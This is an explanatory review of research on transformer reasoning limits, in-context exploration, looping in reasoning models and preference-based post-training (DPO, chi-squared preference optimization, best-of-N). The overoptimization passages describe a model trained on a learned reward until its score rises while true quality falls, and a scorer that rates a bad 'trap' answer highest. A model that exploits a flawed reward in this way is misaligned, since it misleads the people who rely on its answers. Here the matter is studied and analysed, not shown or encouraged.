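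The gain depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length, about ten for 1,000 symbols, adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more on problems that require one step after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments in which written steps helped transformers with few layers on such problems. A looped transformer gets more steps without writing, by running its layers repeatedly before it produces anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), it can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

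More computing power does not guarantee correct answers, even on tiny problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures how large a problem a model can handle before its first mistake. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, got the parity of 11000 wrong and could not tell whether a short string of nested parentheses was balanced. In theory, even one layer is enough to compute the parity of five bits. The result concerns one model and may not hold for its successors or for every setting in which people use it.

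### Exploring within a conversation

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 explore without special training. They gave each model a bandit problem where the best choice didn't depend on the situation, using up to 32 prompt designs per model. In the main version, the model repeatedly chose one of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60 percent of the time, and each of the others did so 40 percent of the time. The prompt contained the rules and the results so far.

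Most versions failed because, in many runs, the model stopped trying the best button early on and never returned to it. GPT-4 with the basic prompt did this in more than 60 percent of 500-round runs. A few versions instead kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

Only one version explored well on this problem. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, repeated instructions to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average payoff and number of presses. The researchers ran it 40 times, for 200 rounds each time, and did the same for a version that replaced the summary with the full list of results. The table compares both with two standard exploration algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and with a greedy rule that always picks the button with the best average so far. On the reward scale, 0 means always choosing a worse button and 1 means always choosing the best.

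| Method | Runs without the best button in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 |
| Greedy rule | 47% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with full list | 12% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 with summary | 3% | 0.54 |

The successful version earned the least reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged it by the first column because rewards over 200 rounds are very noisy, whereas a player who has abandoned the best button cannot recover however long the game lasts. That is reasonable, but the difference between the two GPT-4 versions is about one run out of 40 versus five, so the evidence that the summary helps is only suggestive. The history would also be hard to summarize so neatly in a more complicated problem.

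The study describes models from 2023 and does not show that transformers are inherently unable to explore. Other researchers had already trained transformers to explore by showing them data from suitable algorithms.

### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and sometimes they repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. Pipis, Garg, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, using problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Loops were most common at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token.

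At that setting, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in only 4 percent. A perfect imitator would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a main cause. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent).

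They examined two ways this could happen in a puzzle based on one by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. Five paths lead from a junction, and only one reaches the goal. In the first set of training examples, the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. If the model cannot learn which path is right, it splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely move, so at temperature 0 the model keeps going back. A transformer trained on these examples reached the goal only 5 percent of the time, while choosing a path at random would succeed 20 percent of the time.

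In the second set, the walker picks paths at random until it finds the goal, so there is no hard choice to learn. The trained model still gave some paths slightly higher probability than others, and these differences persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature 0 it kept choosing the same paths and succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent when its choices included some randomness. Training on walks that favoured untried paths raised success at temperature 0 to 100 percent.

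Randomness works well when the errors are small, as in the second case, but it only hides large ones. In a version of the first puzzle whose examples included some wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, against 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues later corrected a mistake in the puzzle experiments and retrained the models, which changed some details but not the main conclusions. The puzzle shows that both mechanisms can produce loops, but how much each contributes in real reasoning models is less certain, because the evidence there is mainly a few worked examples.

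### Training a transformer to keep a state

Next-latent prediction, or NextLat, is meant to make transformers work somewhat more like recurrent networks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a preprint that Krishnamurthy coauthored, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second task to ordinary next-token training. The model must also form internal summaries of the text that let a small extra network predict the next summary from the current one and the next token, which is the same form as an automaton's update rule. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, each summary contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. NextLat does not change the transformer itself, so it can help training find better solutions but cannot lift the depth limit.

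In Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, NextLat raised accuracy from 33 percent with ordinary training to 59 percent. Much of that gain does not depend on summaries, because training the model to predict several tokens ahead reached 57 percent. But on Bachmann and Nagarajan's original path puzzle, NextLat was the only method tested that solved nearly all cases at every size.

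The benefit was much smaller for ordinary language. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests rose only from 58.8 to 59.2 percent, and next-token prediction became slightly worse. The gain in speed was clearer, with text generation up to 3.3 times as fast because the small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once.

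## Preference training, coverage and what post-training adds

Post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, can use either problems whose answers a program can check or people's preferences between answers. Theorists can treat both as contextual bandits, in which the prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. Krishnamurthy has published on post-training since 2024. The main theme of this work is coverage, because training can only reward good answers that appear in the data or in the model's own attempts.

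### Learning from comparisons

In preference training, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption, gives each answer *a* to a prompt *x* a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *a*). People then prefer *a* to *b* with probability

σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. In the classic method, developers first train a reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model, π, to maximize

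average learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)) over the answers π gives. It is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model drifts, and β sets the price of drifting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the expression above satisfies *r*(*x*, *a*) = β log(π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*)) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. That number cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, so the language model itself can stand in for the reward. For a preferred answer *a*₊ and a rejected answer *a*₋, the DPO loss is

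−log σ( β log[π(*a*₊|*x*)/π₀(*a*₊|*x*)] − β log[π(*a*₋|*x*)/π₀(*a*₋|*x*)] ).

The first term inside σ is the model's implied reward for the preferred answer, which is positive if training has made that answer more likely. The second term is the implied reward for the rejected answer. The function σ turns the first reward minus the second into the predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer, and −log makes the loss large when this probability is small. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted probability is 50 percent.

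### Overoptimization and caution

A learned reward is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. Overoptimization occurs when a model is trained to maximize this reward so aggressively that the score rises while the true quality of its answers falls. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty can be too weak.

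One of their examples has a single prompt and a starting model that gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. If there are 100 comparisons, the model gives each of two rare answers 0.5 percent of the time. One rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing, as are all the remaining answers. There is a 13 percent chance that neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, and the learned reward may then swap their values. If it does, DPO with β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 99.5 percent of the time.

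The main change that chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) makes to the DPO loss is to replace log *z* with *z* + log *z*, where *z* = π(*a*|*x*)/π₀(*a*|*x*). It also clips extreme differences. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, log *z* is only 6.9, but *z* + log *z* is about 1,007, so a small rise in probability is enough to express a high reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty allows an answer to become up to about 485 million times as likely, while the new penalty allows a factor of roughly 21. The compared answers come from the starting model, so the data hardly cover the answers it rarely gives, and χPO keeps those answers fairly rare. In the example, χPO gives the worthless answer about 5 percent of the time and the safe one 95 percent.

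The guarantee compares χPO with any other policy π*. With *n* comparisons, χPO's average reward falls short of that policy's by at most a constant times

*V* e²ᴿ √(*C* log(|Π|/δ)/*n*),

with probability at least 1 − δ and a suitable β. Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *V* limits the differences between implied rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. *C* is the average of π*/π₀ over the answers π* gives, so it measures how poorly the data cover that policy. In the example, *C* is 2 for always giving the safe answer and 200 for always giving the good rare one. DPO's data needs can depend on the worst-covered candidate, even when a good policy is well covered.

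The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some setting of the network's weights produces the best policy under the new penalty. Nobody can check the second assumption for a large model. The ideal β depends on *C*, which is unknown. The number of comparisons needed grows as e⁴ᴿ, so the bound is no better than HOMER's as a practical estimate. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which may, for example, be cyclic.

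Krishnamurthy and his coauthors tested χPO and DPO on summarization with a model of about a billion parameters, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline. With a standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5 percent of its comparisons and DPO won 55.8 percent, which is not a significant difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 percent and DPO 38.0 percent. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6 percent, while DPO won 0.5 percent. χPO therefore tolerated bad settings much better than DPO, but the results don't show that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

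Caution makes sense when the comparisons are fixed. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), which Krishnamurthy also coauthored, covers the case where the model can get new comparisons during training. Its method, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages the model to try answers it would otherwise rarely give. Like OLIVE, XPO is optimistic about untried options, and new comparisons can correct that optimism when it is wrong.

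### Drawing many answers

Best-of-N improves answers without further training, by drawing *N* of them and keeping the one a scorer rates highest. With a perfect checker, more draws can only help. But suppose that a model is right 1 percent of the time, while one draw in 1,000 is a bad answer that the scorer rates above all others. This trap wins about 1 percent of the time with 10 draws and 63 percent with 1,000. If the scorer otherwise prefers correct answers, the two effects combine as follows:

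| Draws | At least one correct answer | Trap appears and wins | Best-of-N returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 57% |
| 240 | 91% | 21% | 72% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 37% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 5% |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this can happen in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, they showed that best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy by at most a constant times

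*C* log(1/ε)/*N* + ε√*N*,

where ε is the scorer's typical error on the starting model's answers. The first term shrinks with more draws and the second grows. They also constructed problems where best-of-N really does get worse in this way. The best *N* depends on *C* and ε, which a user usually doesn't know for a given prompt.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty when the model answers:

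1. Draw *N* answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) is 1.
3. Go through a set of draws, accept each with probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), and return the first one accepted.

Suppose the trap scores only slightly above the correct answer, both close to 1, and everything else scores 0. Best-of-N picks the trap whenever it is among the draws. With β = 0.01 and enough draws, the new method picks each of the two roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, so the method is right about 10 times in 11. For a fixed β, more draws cannot push its performance below a guaranteed level.

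On grade-school mathematics, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four scorers, best-of-N with 8,192 draws lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single draw. The new method raised it by 0.9 percent, within the margin of error. With the largest scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy slightly more than the new method did (13.1 against 12.4 percent). Many differences across the tests were not significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but did not tune *N* for best-of-N.

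### Sharpening and coverage

A model can also score its own answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), also coauthored by Krishnamurthy, defines sharpening as shifting a model towards the answers it rates highest, such as those it gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 5 percent of the time and spreads the other 95 percent over thousands of wrong ones. A single draw is usually wrong, but the most probable answer is right. Finding that answer can take a lot of computation, so developers may prefer to train the model to give it directly. Sharpening adds no outside information, and it fails when the model rates a wrong answer highest.

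All these methods need a starting model that gives good answers often enough. Developers usually judge such a model by its next-token loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to real text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed why this loss can mislead. Suppose every question has one right answer. Model A gives it with probability 0.1 every time. Model B always answers nine-tenths of the questions correctly, but gives the right answer to the rest only once in a million tries. The average loss per answer is 2.30 for A and 1.38 for B, so B looks better. Yet if each model gets 100 tries per question and a perfect checker picks out any right answer, A solves practically every question, while B still fails on about a tenth.

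They proposed measuring the coverage profile instead:

Cov_N = probability that π_D(*y*|*x*)/π(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N*,

where *y* is an answer drawn from the training data's distribution, π_D. It is the share of answers that the model makes at least *N* times too rare, so lower is better. At *N* = 100 it is 0 for model A and 10 percent for model B. The loss averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which hides how the errors are distributed.

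The coverage principle is that next-token training tends to produce good coverage even when the loss is still poor. A model that gives far too little probability to many of the training answers incurs a large loss on each, so it cannot have the lowest training loss. Chen and colleagues proved bounds on coverage that, unlike the loss, do not depend directly on answer length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage better predicted success when many answers were sampled.

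Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that some setting of the model matches the data distribution exactly, which nobody can verify for a large language model. The coverage profile is also generally impossible to measure, since π_D is unknown, although they offer substitutes for choosing between saved versions of a model. The data must also already contain good answers to the task. They proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, but for reinforcement learning they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

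### Selecting and improving strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested what reinforcement learning adds when the experimenters control which strategies a model has learned. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. In evaluation problems, which suit working forwards, the model gets a number and a list of operations and must find the result. In inversion problems, which suit working backwards, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

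The researchers first trained models on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five operations. Each model trained on only forward solutions, only backward ones, or a random mixture. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers on problems that were either as easy as these or harder. The table gives accuracy on new problems with six to nine operations.

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Mixed |
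|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning on harder problems | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

The mixed model did best mainly because it learned within about 40 training steps which strategy to use for each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. Strategy improvement, or getting better at a known strategy, was slower and needed harder problems. It raised the backward-only model from 38.9 to 96.0 percent on inversion problems, but that model stayed at about 12 percent on evaluation problems and never learned forward reasoning.

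The researchers also chained several problems together, so each answer fed into the next. Models that had seen worked examples of two-problem chains learned to solve chains of three to five. Models without such examples did not improve, although they could solve each problem separately. The experiment shows how much the earlier data matter in this setting, but it used one small model, an artificial task and at most 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

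### Choosing the training problems

Two papers on curricula revisit a question from Krishnamurthy's thesis about how much a learner gains by choosing its own data. If a model already solves 99 percent of the problems in a collection, 1,000 worked solutions to random problems will include only about 10 for problems it cannot yet solve. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, analysed a method that uses the model's failures to choose which problems to train on next. They proved that this method can require exponentially fewer worked solutions than training on a fixed selection. In reinforcement learning, starting with a weak model mainly adds a one-time amount of extra work, which hardly grows with the accuracy wanted. The proofs require no assumptions about how hard the problems are or how often each kind occurs.

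*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies a curriculum that the learner makes by cutting long problems into short ones. The method trains models on the short pieces and combines them to solve the original problem. Combining is part of the method here, whereas the models in *Select and Improve* had to learn it and failed without examples.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

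Researchers often test this by comparing a model's pass@K, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds, before and after post-training. If post-training only makes solutions the original model could already produce more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, mainly for mathematics and code.

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found that post-training reduced coverage in tasks that require using tools over many steps. With 128 attempts at each task in a shopping simulation, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma-4-31B solved every time from 0 to 26 percent, but also raised the share it never solved from 12.4 to 44 percent. In 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark, post-training reduced the benefit of extra attempts, even after an adjustment for higher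 initial accuracy.

This is strong evidence that post-training often narrows what a model tries. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, because the developers had not fully disclosed how they trained these models. The original models also had a special prompt and more lenient handling of their tool calls, which made the post-trained models worse. The narrowing may be partly avoidable. When Oh and colleagues adjusted the randomness of attempts during reinforcement learning to suit each task's difficulty, both single-attempt accuracy and pass@K improved.

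By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that long reinforcement learning on varied, difficult tasks extends what a model can solve. Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it previously had only separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their own result on chained problems is in tension with this, and suggest that the outcome depends on details of the setting. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued that pass@K can overstate the original model's ability, because it counts correct final answers even when the reasoning is wrong. That objection is weaker for tool-use tasks, where the tests also check intermediate steps.

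The kind of reward may explain part of the disagreement. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned the task, while one that started at about 0.5 percent did not. They report that rewarding partial progress can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. In the quotation task, however, that reward measured how close each attempt was to the target, so it supplied much of the information the model lacked.

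The disagreement is also about what counts as new. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to solving it nearly every time is much more useful in practice, even though pass@K may show no new ability. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge in their experiments, but they do not conclude that reinforcement learning cannot produce them. They say that perhaps the most important question their work leaves open is how reinforcement learning gets beyond selecting and refining existing strategies.
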